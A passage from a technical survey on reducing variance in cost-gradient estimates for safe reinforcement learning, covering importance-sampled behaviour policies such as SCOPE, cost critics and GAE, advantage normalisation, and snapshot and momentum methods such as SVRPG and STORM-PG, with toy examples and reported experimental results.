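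*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) states more generally that the variance of the weighted gradient grows with the $\chi^2$-divergence between the two trajectory distributions, which can be infinite even for simple Gaussian policies. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), a standard way of reducing policy-gradient variance also no longer applies, because the weight depends on the whole trajectory. Per-decision importance sampling is a partial remedy that multiplies the cost at step $k$ only by the ratios up to step $k$. Early costs then have moderate weights, but late costs still have extreme ones.

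A sampler that learns which sequences to favour can do far better than one that raises every risk by the same factor. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model produces a rare output. The method adjusts a copy of the model until the output becomes common, and holds the copy closer to the original whenever the weights become unstable. For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the paper's most easily checked setting, even including the computation used to adjust the copy. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small language model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than $10^{-7}$ were within about a factor of 16 of the truth. The method estimates probabilities rather than gradients, and an error of that size would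 make it useless for enforcing a limit of 25, but the accuracy is impressive because plain sampling would almost never produce such events.

### Behaviour policies that cut variance

The behaviour policy collects the data, and the target policy is the one the agent wants to evaluate or improve. Collecting data with the target policy itself rarely gives the most accurate estimates. The ideal sampler draws each outcome $x$ in proportion to $P(x)\,|f(x)|$, where $P(x)$ is the outcome's probability under the target policy and $f(x)$ is the quantity being averaged. If $f$ never changes sign, every importance-weighted sample has the same value, so the variance is zero. Finding this sampler exactly would require already knowing the value being estimated, so practical methods approximate it.

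For the robot that cuts through a hazard with probability 0.2, the ideal sampler for estimating the cost gradient would make the robot cut through on every run, because only cutting through gives a non-zero product of cost and score. Each run has a weight of 0.2 and gives $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, exactly the true gradient. This removes the noise from the estimate, but the robot enters the hazard on every run.

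For episodes with many steps, Goodall and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on policy evaluation. The behaviour policy chooses actions in proportion to

$$\pi(a\mid s)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[G^2\mid s,a\bigr]},$$

where $G$ is the return after taking action $a$ and following the target policy from then on. Actions that can lead to large returns, positive or negative, become more frequent. The mean squared return obeys a recursion much like that of an ordinary value function, so the agent can learn it with one more network.

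For episodic cost in the toy problem, the rule raises the probability of the risky action only from 2.5% to 2.6% at the first step, because one action matters little compared with the 25 units of cost still to come. At the last step, it raises the probability to 100%. Keeping the early changes small prevents the product of ratios from becoming extreme.

Goodall and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased if the weights are not truncated. They also prove that, if it uses full sampled returns as well, it has no more variance than sampling from the target policy. Their experiments truncate the weights at 1.0 or 1.5, which reintroduces some bias. On simulated robots, the method mostly beat PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. On the four-legged Ant, for example, the average return over ten runs rose from 1,106 to 1,690 with the best truncation settings. They tuned those settings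 but not PPO's parameters, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method.

Molaei, Paczolay and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the variance of the gradient directly in *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling*. Their behaviour policy favours actions whose contribution to the gradient is large and lies along the expected direction. The method learned faster than a simple on-policy baseline on both tasks tested, balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot run. The update also needs the ratio of how often the policy being trained and the behaviour policy visit each state, which an agent would have to estimate.

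None of these methods limits the harm done while collecting data. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, add such a limit. Their method, SCOPE, looks for the behaviour policy that minimises the variance of the estimated reward, subject to

$$J_C(q) \le (1+\epsilon)\,J_C(\pi),$$

so that collecting the data costs at most a factor $1+\epsilon$ more than running the target policy would. Solving this for the whole episode at once is hard. SCOPE works backwards from the last step and solves a small convex problem for each state, requiring the expected future cost from that state to stay within the same factor. Since the target policy always satisfies this condition, a solution always exists and cannot have more variance than ordinary on-policy sampling. The procedure learns what it needs from logged data before it runs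 anything new.

Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0$ in their experiments, so that SCOPE should incur no more cost than the target policy. They compared it with ODI, an earlier method by two of the same authors that minimises variance and ignores cost. The table gives their results on simulated robots, scaled so that on-policy sampling equals 1. The equal-accuracy columns give the total cost incurred in reaching the same precision.

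| Task | SCOPE variance | SCOPE cost per episode | SCOPE cost for equal accuracy | ODI variance | ODI cost per episode | ODI cost for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 1.14 |
| Hopper | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.52 | 0.82 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.74 | 0.62 |
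| Walker | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.03 |

ODI has slightly lower variance on all five tasks, but it incurs 40 to 74% more cost per episode, which more than cancels the gain on three of them. SCOPE matches the accuracy of on-policy sampling with 25 to 57.5% less cost. The paper's appendix reports a reduction of 51 to 53% in two grid worlds. The main text gives 57.5% for them, which looks like a mistake because that is the figure for the inverted pendulum.

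The setting is milder than Safety Gym. Robot episodes last 100 steps, the cost is the size of the motor commands, and the behaviour policy controls only one discretised dimension of the action. The cost limit is relative to the target policy's cost, so a dangerous target policy permits an equally dangerous behaviour policy. The guarantees hold for the exact solution, which SCOPE only approximates from logged data.

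SCOPE also reduces the variance of reward estimates, but its advantage may not carry over to cost gradients. The behaviour policy can often find actions that are informative about rewards and no more dangerous than the usual ones, whereas the actions that are informative about costs tend to be dangerous. With $\epsilon = 0$, the robot at the hazard can cut through at most 20% of the time, as often as it does already, and the standard deviation of its gradient estimate stays at 0.32. With $\epsilon = 1$, it can cut through up to 40% of the time, and the standard deviation falls to 0.20. The extra violations harm nobody in a simulator, but the designer of a physical robot has to decide how many to accept for a more accurate gradient.

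## Cost critics and generalised advantage estimation

A cost critic learns to predict future cost, and the agent uses its predictions to approximate cost advantages. Using predictions instead of sampled costs removes the noise from chance events later in the episode, but errors in the predictions can bias the cost gradient. To separate this bias from the effect of discounting, we assume for now that γ is fixed and that the goal is to control the cost discounted by γ.

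### Training a cost critic

The usual critic, $\hat V_C(s)$, predicts the cost that the current policy will incur from state $s$ onward. The agent trains it by regression, running the policy, giving each visited state a target, and adjusting the network to reduce the squared difference between prediction and target. The simplest target is the cost that the agent went on to incur in that episode. This target is correct on average but noisy. At the first step of the toy problem, it has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 4.9.

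Bootstrapping replaces most of the sampled cost with the critic's own prediction for the next state:

$$y_t = c_t + \gamma\,\hat V_C(s_{t+1}).$$

Only one step of cost is now random, and in the toy problem the target's standard deviation falls to 0.16. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains its cost critics on this target, with the prediction set to zero where the episode terminates. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) uses a critic that takes the action as well as the state, and averages its prediction for the next state over the policy's actions. Taking the highest prediction among the possible next actions, as Q-learning does for rewards, would make no sense for costs because the agent isn't trying to maximise them.

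The drawback is that prediction errors feed back into the targets. Suppose the fitted prediction is always 0.01 below its target. This lowers the target of the preceding state, which lowers the one before that, and the total error grows to $0.01/(1-\gamma)$, or 1 for $\gamma = 0.99$. At a constant cost of 0.025 per step, the correct prediction is 2.5, so the fitted prediction is 40% too low. With sampled costs as targets, the error would stay at 0.01.

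### From one-step errors to GAE

After each step, the agent can compare the critic's prediction with what happened. The one-step prediction error is

$$\delta_t = c_t + \gamma \hat V_C(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_C(s_t).$$

A positive error means the step turned out more costly than the critic predicted. If the critic is exact, the average of $\delta_t$ for a given state and action is $Q_C(s_t,a_t) - V_C(s_t)$, the cost advantage. A single error therefore estimates the advantage, though it relies on the critic for all costs after the first step.

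The agent can rely on the critic less by waiting $n$ steps before using its prediction:

$$\hat A^{(n)}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\gamma^l c_{t+l} + \gamma^n \hat V_C(s_{t+n}) - \hat V_C(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\gamma^l\delta_{t+l}.$$

The second equality holds because the intermediate predictions cancel when the errors are added up. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed for rewards, averages these estimates over all $n$ and gives the $n$-step estimate a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that covers more than $l$ steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. This gives

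$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is $\delta_t$. It has little noise, but it uses only one observed cost and takes the rest from the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, all the critic's predictions cancel except $\hat V_C(s_t)$, leaving the sampled discounted cost minus a baseline. Critic errors then cause no bias, but the estimate includes all the noise from later steps. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the estimate uses observed costs for an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps before using the critic's prediction. This average is 2 steps for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 20 for $\lambda = 0.95$.

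### Which critic errors matter

Let $e(s) = \hat V_C(s) - V_C(s)$ be the critic's error in state $s$. Substituting it into the formula for GAE gives

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\text{exact}} - e(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,e(s_{t+l+1}),$$

where $\hat A_t^{\text{exact}}$ is the estimate that an exact critic would give. Its average is the true advantage for every λ, so with an exact critic λ affects only the noise. The term $-e(s_t)$ does not depend on the action and acts as an error in the baseline, which adds noise but no bias. The last term causes bias, but only if the action influences which errors the agent meets later. A critic that is too low by the same amount in every state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A critic that is too low only near hazards makes the actions that lead there look safer than they are.

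In the toy problem, a critic that ignores the time step and always predicts 12.5 is wrong by up to 12.5, but the error is harmless because it doesn't depend on the robot's actions. With this critic and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 40. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0 reduces this to 5.1, because the predictions for neighbouring steps then cancel everywhere except at the end of the episode.

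As an example of bias, suppose steering left takes a robot into a hazard 20 steps later, at a cost of 1, and steering right avoids it. The true difference between the two advantages is 1. If the critic predicts only a fraction $f$ of the coming cost in the states leading to the hazard, the estimated difference, with $\gamma = 1$, averages $f + (1-f)\lambda^{20}$. The table compares this with the noise in the toy problem.

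| λ | Average steps before the critic takes over | Estimated difference, critic predicts none of the cost | Estimated difference, critic predicts 60% | Standard deviation in the toy problem, exact critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 5.2 |
| 1 | Whole episode | 1 | 1 | 17.9 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.95 adds very little noise here, but raising it from 0.95 to 1 more than triples the noise. A value slightly below 1 therefore looks like a good compromise for long episodes, unless the cost arrives so late that most of the credit has to come from an inaccurate critic.

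### Evidence from CPO

In their experiments with CPO, Achiam and colleagues trained separate reward and cost critics and found that a separate λ for each worked best. They used 0.95 for reward and tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 for cost. The simple Point robot performed equally well with all three cost values, but the more complex robots needed a value below 1, because at 1 the algorithm substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues settled on 0.5 for these robots, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

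It may seem odd that removing the critic's bias should make the gradient too large. Each entry of the estimated gradient $\hat b$ can be correct on average while the vector as a whole is too long, because noise adds to its length in every direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat b\rVert^2 = \lVert b\rVert^2 + \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(\hat b_i).$$

If the true gradient has length 1 and each of 4,000 parameters adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimated gradient has a typical length of 3.3. CPO then overestimates how much a step will reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it fits their observation.

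They attribute the difference between robots to dimension, but the number of episodes per batch also changes. The figures below are their batch sizes divided by the episode lengths.

| Task | Episodes per batch | λ for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 3,333 | 1 |
| Point-Circle | 769 to 1,000 | 1 |
| Ant-Circle | 200 | 0.5 |
| Ant-Gather | At least 200 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 0.5 |

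The Point robot's episodes were short and numerous, so its sampled costs had little noise for a critic to remove. Ant's policy network has only about 1.6 times as many parameters as Point's. The results therefore support a λ below 1 when episodes are long and few, but do not show how much the robot's complexity matters.

The preference for 0.5 may also depend on how these experiments defined cost. In every experiment except Point-Gather, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This moves part of the cost closer to the action responsible for it, so a short look-ahead misses less. However, in Ant-Gather they gave the added term a weight of only 0.01 and still chose 0.5.

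### Evidence from SB-TRPO

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) obtained good results without a critic. The algorithm is for tasks in which no unsafe event is acceptable. At each update, it finds the step within the trust region that would reduce cost the most, and requires the actual step to achieve a fixed fraction, called the safety bias, of that reduction. The rest of the step can go towards reward.

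The experiments use the hardest versions of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 20,000 steps per update and five random seeds. One variant of the algorithm uses sampled discounted returns, and the other uses GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$. An episode counts as safe if it incurs no cost, and "safe reward" is the average return with unsafe episodes counted as zero.

| Advantage estimate | Safety bias | Point Goal: safe episodes | Point Goal: safe reward | Car Goal: safe episodes | Car Goal: safe reward |
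|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled returns | 0.75 | 68% | 1.6 | 66% | 1.4 |
| GAE | 0.75 | 51% | 5.0 | 40% | 5.9 |
| GAE | 0.80 | 69% | 1.7 | 62% | 2.3 |

At the same safety bias, GAE produced three to four times the safe reward of sampled returns but far fewer safe episodes. Raising GAE's safety bias to 0.80 removed most of the difference. The two variants performed almost identically on Point Goal, while on Car Goal GAE kept a somewhat higher reward with slightly less safety. On a swimming robot with a speed limit, sampled returns gave a safe reward of 48 against 18 for the retuned GAE, both with 98% safe episodes, but the results varied so much between runs that the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

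Dropping the critics reduced the time per update by a factor of 31 on Point Goal. That figure excludes the time the robot runs to collect data, so the saving in total training time would be smaller. The critic-free variant also has no reward critic, so the comparison can't isolate the contribution of the cost critic.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because the algorithms use the cost gradient differently. CPO sets the change in cost that it predicts from $b$ against the remaining allowance, $d - J_C(\pi_k)$. The allowance stays the same if $b$ is too long, so an overlong $b$ changes the step. SB-TRPO computes one step for reward, $\Delta_R$, and one for cost, $\Delta_C$, whose lengths the trust region determines. It then mixes them, giving the cost step a weight of

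$$\mu = \frac{b^{\top}\Delta_R - k\,b^{\top}\Delta_C}{b^{\top}\Delta_R - b^{\top}\Delta_C},$$

where $k$ is the safety bias, or a weight of zero if the reward step already reduces cost enough. Doubling $b$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator and leaves $\Delta_C$ unchanged, so the final step is the same. Overestimating the size of the cost gradient can make CPO unsafe but has no effect on SB-TRPO.

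Noise also changes the gradient's direction, and SB-TRPO has no protection against that. Wagner and colleagues suspect that gradient noise and sparse costs partly explain why no method they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. A more direct test would run both algorithms on the same tasks and change only the λ used for cost. Wagner and colleagues ran CPO and their other baselines with the default settings of SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They list a λ of 0.95 for these settings and no separate value for cost.

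### Extending the surrogate bounds to GAE

CPO's guarantee assumes exact cost advantages, but its implementation uses GAE. Yang, Ji and colleagues, in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, tried to close this gap with a bound that contains the GAE advantage itself. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$, it is

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\lambda}_{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\Bigl[A_C^{\text{GAE}}(s,a) + K_\lambda\,\epsilon\,D_{TV}(\pi,\pi')[s]\Bigr],$$

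with

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}, \qquad K_\lambda = \frac{2\tilde\gamma\,\bigl(\gamma\lambda(|S|-1)+1\bigr)}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma\lambda)}.$$

The first term in the brackets is the surrogate, and the second is a penalty added because the new policy will visit different states. The penalty grows with $D_{TV}$, half the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and with $\epsilon$, the largest average size of a one-step error under the new policy. $|S|$ is the number of states.

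The distribution $d^\lambda_\pi$ describes a process that jumps ahead a random number of steps, with longer jumps for larger λ. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the new discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ is 0.83, and the factor in front of the expectation is about 6 instead of CPO's 100. The factor in front is smaller because each GAE advantage already sums errors from many steps. With $\lambda = 0$, $\tilde\gamma$ equals γ and the bound reduces to CPO's.

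The bound has limited practical use as a guarantee. Its penalty grows with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous sensor readings. Even with 1,000 states, the factor multiplying $\epsilon D_{TV}$ is about 47 times as large for $\lambda = 0.95$ as for $\lambda = 0$. The bound also uses the old policy's true cost values, so it does not account for errors in a learned critic.

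The published formula is also mistaken, because its penalty vanishes at $\lambda = 1$. Suppose a robot enters a corridor with probability 0.1 and, once inside, takes a risky action with probability 0.1 at a cost of 1. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, the expected cost rises from $0.01\gamma$ to $0.04\gamma$. The surrogate counts each change separately and predicts a rise of at most $0.02\gamma$, so the bound fails without a penalty to cover the remainder.

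The resulting algorithm, CUP, first improves reward and then moves the policy back towards the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. It replaces the theoretical penalty with one whose coefficient the user chooses. In an earlier version of the paper, *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), the algorithm had an average return of 2,026 on the one-legged Hopper robot at a cost of 80, just under the limit of 82.75. CPO had a return of 876 at a cost of 77. The two algorithms also optimise the policy differently, so the gain may have little to do with the new bound. When Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero on Point Goal, CUP's average cost was 110, compared with 9.3 for CPO, though CPO's reward was negative.

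### Underestimated costs

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that cost critics tend to underestimate cost, and that this causes many of the constraint violations during training. They attribute the bias to the agent's search for actions with low predicted cost, since some predictions are low only by mistake. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's prediction for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each prediction is correct on average, but the lower of the two averages 9, because it is 8 in three cases out of four. Bootstrapping then passes this error on to earlier states.

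To measure the bias, Gao and colleagues compared the critics' predictions for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They did this for CPO and PID Lagrangian, a method whose multiplier also responds to the trend in cost. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost across the environments tested.

The measured underestimation is more convincing than the explanation for it. Q-learning chooses the lowest prediction, and a similar problem arises when a policy directly follows the gradient of an action-value critic. CPO's critic predicts the cost of a state under the current policy, and its training involves no such choice. Delay could also cause underestimation. If the policy becomes more dangerous, a critic fitted to earlier data will predict too low a cost until it catches up. Rare catastrophes could have the same effect, since most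 batches contain none.

The effect on the gradient also depends on where the critic errs. A uniform underestimate of any size does not bias the policy gradient. The measured predictions are too low overall, but the harm comes from the critic underestimating cost more in dangerous states than in safe ones.

The proposed remedy, MICE, concentrates on dangerous states. It stores states in which the agent has incurred cost and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in this memory. The closer the match, the larger the extra cost $c^I$ that MICE adds to the critic's target:

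$$y_t = c_t + \beta\,c^I_t + \gamma\,\hat Q_C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

The coefficient β rises when the critic underestimates the sampled discounted costs and drops when it overestimates them. β also shrinks during training, so the extra cost eventually disappears.

With MICE, predictions were much closer to the measured costs, and the agents violated the limit of 25 less often than with the baseline methods while earning similar rewards. Some of the improvement may come from extra caution, because adding cost near past violations has a similar effect to lowering the limit. But an ablation suggests that caution alone isn't enough. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

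Zhang and Guo try to prevent the opposite error, predicting too much cost. They penalise the square of their critic's predictions and cap the value they use to adjust the reward at the cost limit. Even a weak penalty has a large effect because the critic bootstraps, learning from its own predictions. For a tabular critic with a constant cost $c$ per step and a penalty weight of 0.01, the prediction converges to $c/(1 + 0.01 - \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is half the correct value.

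Hou and colleagues train five cost critics, each on a random 80% of the samples, and penalise actions for which the critics' predictions differ. All five critics learn from the same bootstrapped target, so an error in the target can make all their predictions wrong without making them differ. The penalty is also very small. With the default settings, a standard deviation of 1 between the critics' predictions adds about 0.002 to the cost advantage.

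### One critic or two

A Lagrangian method could use a single critic for the penalised reward, $r - \nu c$. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (2018) trains its policy on such a reward. A single critic should predict $V_R(s) - \nu V_C(s)$, where $V_R$ is the expected future reward. With exact critics and the same λ, one critic and two give identical advantages, because GAE is linear in rewards, costs and predictions.

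A single critic that predicts future reward minus ν times future cost becomes inaccurate when ν changes. Suppose a state has an expected future reward of 20 and an expected future cost of 2.5. If ν rises from 1 to 1.5, the correct prediction falls from 17.5 to 16.25, even though neither the policy nor the environment has changed. Separate critics for reward and cost remain correct, and the agent combines their advantages using the new ν.

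After ν changes, a single critic's error is the change in ν times $V_C(s)$ until the critic catches up. The error is largest in the most dangerous states, so it biases the gradient. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate weights the current step's cost by the new ν and all later costs by the old ν. The policy therefore responds too weakly for a while after a violation raises ν, and remains too cautious when ν falls.

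A single critic avoids training a second network and may be good enough if ν changes slowly. Separate critics also allow different values of λ for reward and cost, which Achiam and colleagues found useful. Trust-region methods such as CPO need separate advantages because they use the two gradients in different parts of the problem.

### Normalising cost advantages

Many policy gradient implementations normalise advantages by subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps the size of updates similar across tasks. Subtracting the mean acts as a baseline and does little harm, but dividing by the standard deviation matters when the agent must weigh reward against cost.

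Hou and colleagues normalise the two kinds of advantage separately, so that large rewards do not drown out the cost signal. If $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages, and their means are zero, the combined advantage without the disagreement penalty is

$$\frac{A_R}{\sigma_R} - \nu\,\frac{A_C}{\sigma_C} = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\left(A_R - \nu\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}\,A_C\right).$$

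Each unit of cost therefore counts as much as $\nu\sigma_R/\sigma_C$ units of reward, instead of ν. With $\sigma_R = 2$, $\sigma_C = 0.1$ and $\nu = 1$, this weight is 20. If $\sigma_C$ halves because the policy has become safer, the weight doubles to 40 even though ν is unchanged.

The multiplier ν can correct for the effect of normalisation over successive updates. If the higher effective penalty pushes cost below the limit, ν falls until reward and cost are balanced again. Normalisation therefore need not change the final policy, but it can cause swings during training. It also makes a fixed penalty or a cap on ν, such as the cap of 50 used by Hou and colleagues, hard to interpret.

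Rare costs create a worse problem. In a batch without violations, the cost advantages consist entirely of changes and errors in the critic's predictions. These may be tiny, but dividing by their standard deviation makes them as large as the cost advantages in any other batch. If ν is above zero, the policy then takes a full-sized step to reduce a cost without direct evidence from the batch. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this.

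In CPO, dividing the cost advantages by $\sigma_C$ would rescale $b$ but leave $J_C(\pi_k) - d$ in its original units, so the algorithm would miscalculate how far the policy has to move to satisfy the constraint. The division would not change SB-TRPO's step.

The same issue arises in group-based training of language models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a developer normalises safety costs in the same way. If one answer out of eight has a cost of 1 and the others have none, its normalised advantage is 2.65. If four of the eight have a cost of 1, each of them gets an advantage of only 1. Raising the cost of every violation from 1 to 100 changes neither number, so the training signal does not reflect how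 serious a violation is.

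## Reusing past gradients

Even with a baseline or a critic, the agent estimates the cost gradient from scratch at every update. The policy changes only a little between updates, so the previous gradient is usually close to the current one. Several methods therefore start from an old gradient and use new data mainly to estimate how much it has changed. This removes much of the noise when the old and new policies are nearly identical. But over long episodes, even a modest difference between the policies can make the resulting estimate noisier than a fresh one.

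### Snapshots

The idea comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the model's loss on example $i$, and $f(\theta)$ the average loss over all examples. Stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG) occasionally saves a snapshot $\tilde\theta$ of the parameters and computes the exact gradient there. For each later update it draws a random example and uses

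$$v_t = \nabla f(\tilde\theta) + \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t) - \nabla \ell_i(\tilde\theta).$$

The last term has mean $\nabla f(\tilde\theta)$, so $v_t$ has the right mean. This term is a control variate because an example's old gradient predicts its new one. While $\theta_t$ stays close to $\tilde\theta$, the two gradients nearly cancel, which removes most of the noise.

*Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Papini, Binaghi and colleagues, 2018) adapted SVRG to reinforcement learning as SVRPG. An agent has no finite set of examples, so SVRPG estimates the snapshot gradient from a large batch of episodes. A harder problem is that new episodes come from the current policy, while the snapshot gradient is an average over episodes from the snapshot policy.

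In the toy problem, suppose the robot's probability of a risky action has fallen from 0.03 at the snapshot to 0.025 now, so its expected cost has fallen from 30 to 25. The true cost gradients are 29.1 and 24.4. If the baseline is the expected total cost, an episode with $N$ risky actions gives an estimate of $(N-30)^2$ for the snapshot policy and $(N-25)^2$ for the current one. But on episodes from the current policy, $(N-30)^2$ averages 49.4 instead of 29.1. Plain SVRG would therefore give $29.1 + 24.4 - 49.4 = 4.1$ on average, instead of the correct 24.4.

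An importance weight corrects this. Let $\hat b(\tau;\theta)$ be the cost gradient estimated from trajectory $\tau$ at parameters $\theta$, and let $\bar b(\tilde\theta)$ be the average from the snapshot batch. With $B$ new trajectories, SVRPG uses

$$v_t = \bar b(\tilde\theta) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\Bigl[\hat b(\tau_j;\theta_t) - w(\tau_j)\,\hat b(\tau_j;\tilde\theta)\Bigr], \qquad w(\tau) = \prod_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

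The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the agent can compute $w$ from its two policies. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Save the current parameters as $\tilde\theta$, run a large batch of $M$ episodes, and compute $\bar b(\tilde\theta)$.
2. Run $B$ episodes with the current policy, where $B$ is much smaller than $M$.
3. Compute $v_t$ and update the policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $m$ updates, then take a new snapshot.

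A constrained method would do the same for the reward gradient.

### When the weight becomes too noisy

The weight corrects the mean but adds noise. The table gives the exact result for the toy problem when the current expected cost is 25. It uses the same batch sizes as Papini and colleagues, $M = 100$ and $B = 10$. Ten fresh episodes alone would give a standard error of 11.0.

| Expected cost at the snapshot | Variance of the weight | Standard deviation of one episode's correction | Standard error of $v_t$ |
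|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 25.5 | 0.01 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 26 | 0.04 | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| 27.5 | 0.29 | 49.1 | 16.0 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 176 | 56 |

By the time the expected cost has fallen by 2, the ten fresh episodes give a more accurate estimate without the snapshot. The snapshot also requires episodes of its own. With ten updates per snapshot, SVRPG uses an average of 20 episodes per update, and 20 fresh episodes would give a standard error of 7.8.

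As with other whole-trajectory weights, the noise compounds over the episode. If $\tilde p$ and $p$ are the snapshot's and the current policy's probabilities of a risky action, the mean squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \left(1 + \frac{(\tilde p - p)^2}{p(1-p)}\right)^{T}.$$

For $\tilde p = 0.03$ and $p = 0.025$, the variance of the weight is 0.11 over 100 steps, 1.8 over 1,000 steps and about 28,000 over 10,000 steps.

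Short policy steps keep this growth in check. Xu, Gao and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, prove that

$$\operatorname{Var}(w) \le T\,(2TG^2 + F)(W+1)\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta_t\rVert^2,$$

where $G$ bounds the size of the score and $F$ the size of its derivative. Halving the distance between the policies divides the bound by four. However, $W$ is an assumed upper limit on the variance of the weights that the algorithm encounters, so the proof takes for granted that they never get out of hand. In practice the designer has to ensure this by taking short steps and frequent snapshots. Papini and colleagues choose the moment for a new snapshot automatically, from the step sizes proposed by Adam, an optimiser that takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy.

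Another remedy is to truncate the weights, which limits their variance but introduces bias. With the snapshot at a cost of 30, a cap of 1.5 would reduce the weight of every episode with at least 30 risky actions, which is about half of the snapshot policy's episodes. The correction would then subtract too little, making the estimated cost gradient too large. Papini and colleagues instead divide by the sum of the weights rather than by $B$, which also reduces noise but adds some bias.

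Second-order information can avoid the weight altogether. The change in the gradient between two policies equals the second derivative of the cost times the change in parameters, averaged over the straight line between them. Xu and colleagues' proof contains the necessary formula for rewards, which for cost reads

$$\nabla^2 J_C = \mathbb{E}\left[C(\tau)\bigl(SS^{\top} + \nabla_\theta S\bigr)\right],$$

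where $S$ is the sum of the scores. The agent can pick a random point on the line, run that policy, and estimate the product of this matrix with the parameter change without building the matrix. Since the episodes come from the policy at that point, they need no weight. The estimate is still noisy, because it multiplies the total cost by products of scores, but with bounded costs and scores its variance grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially.

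### Recursive momentum

Snapshots grow stale, and replacing them takes large batches. Cutkosky and Orabona (2019), in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*, removed the need for these batches with a method called STORM, which corrects the gradient from the previous update instead of a distant snapshot. Yuan, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Recursive Momentum for Policy Gradient Methods*, added importance weights to obtain STORM-PG. For cost, with one episode per update, the estimate is

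$$v_{t+1} = \hat b(\tau;\theta_{t+1}) + (1-\alpha)\bigl[v_t - w(\tau)\,\hat b(\tau;\theta_t)\bigr],$$

where $\tau$ comes from the policy with parameters $\theta_{t+1}$, $w$ converts it to the previous policy, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the agent forgets the past and uses only the fresh gradient. The algorithm is short:

1. Compute $v_0$ from one large batch.
2. Update the policy along $v_t$ and run a few episodes with the new policy.
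3. Compute the gradient of each episode at the new and the old parameters, and weight the old one.
4. Combine them into $v_{t+1}$ and return to step 2.

STORM-PG uses per-decision weights, which are milder for early costs.

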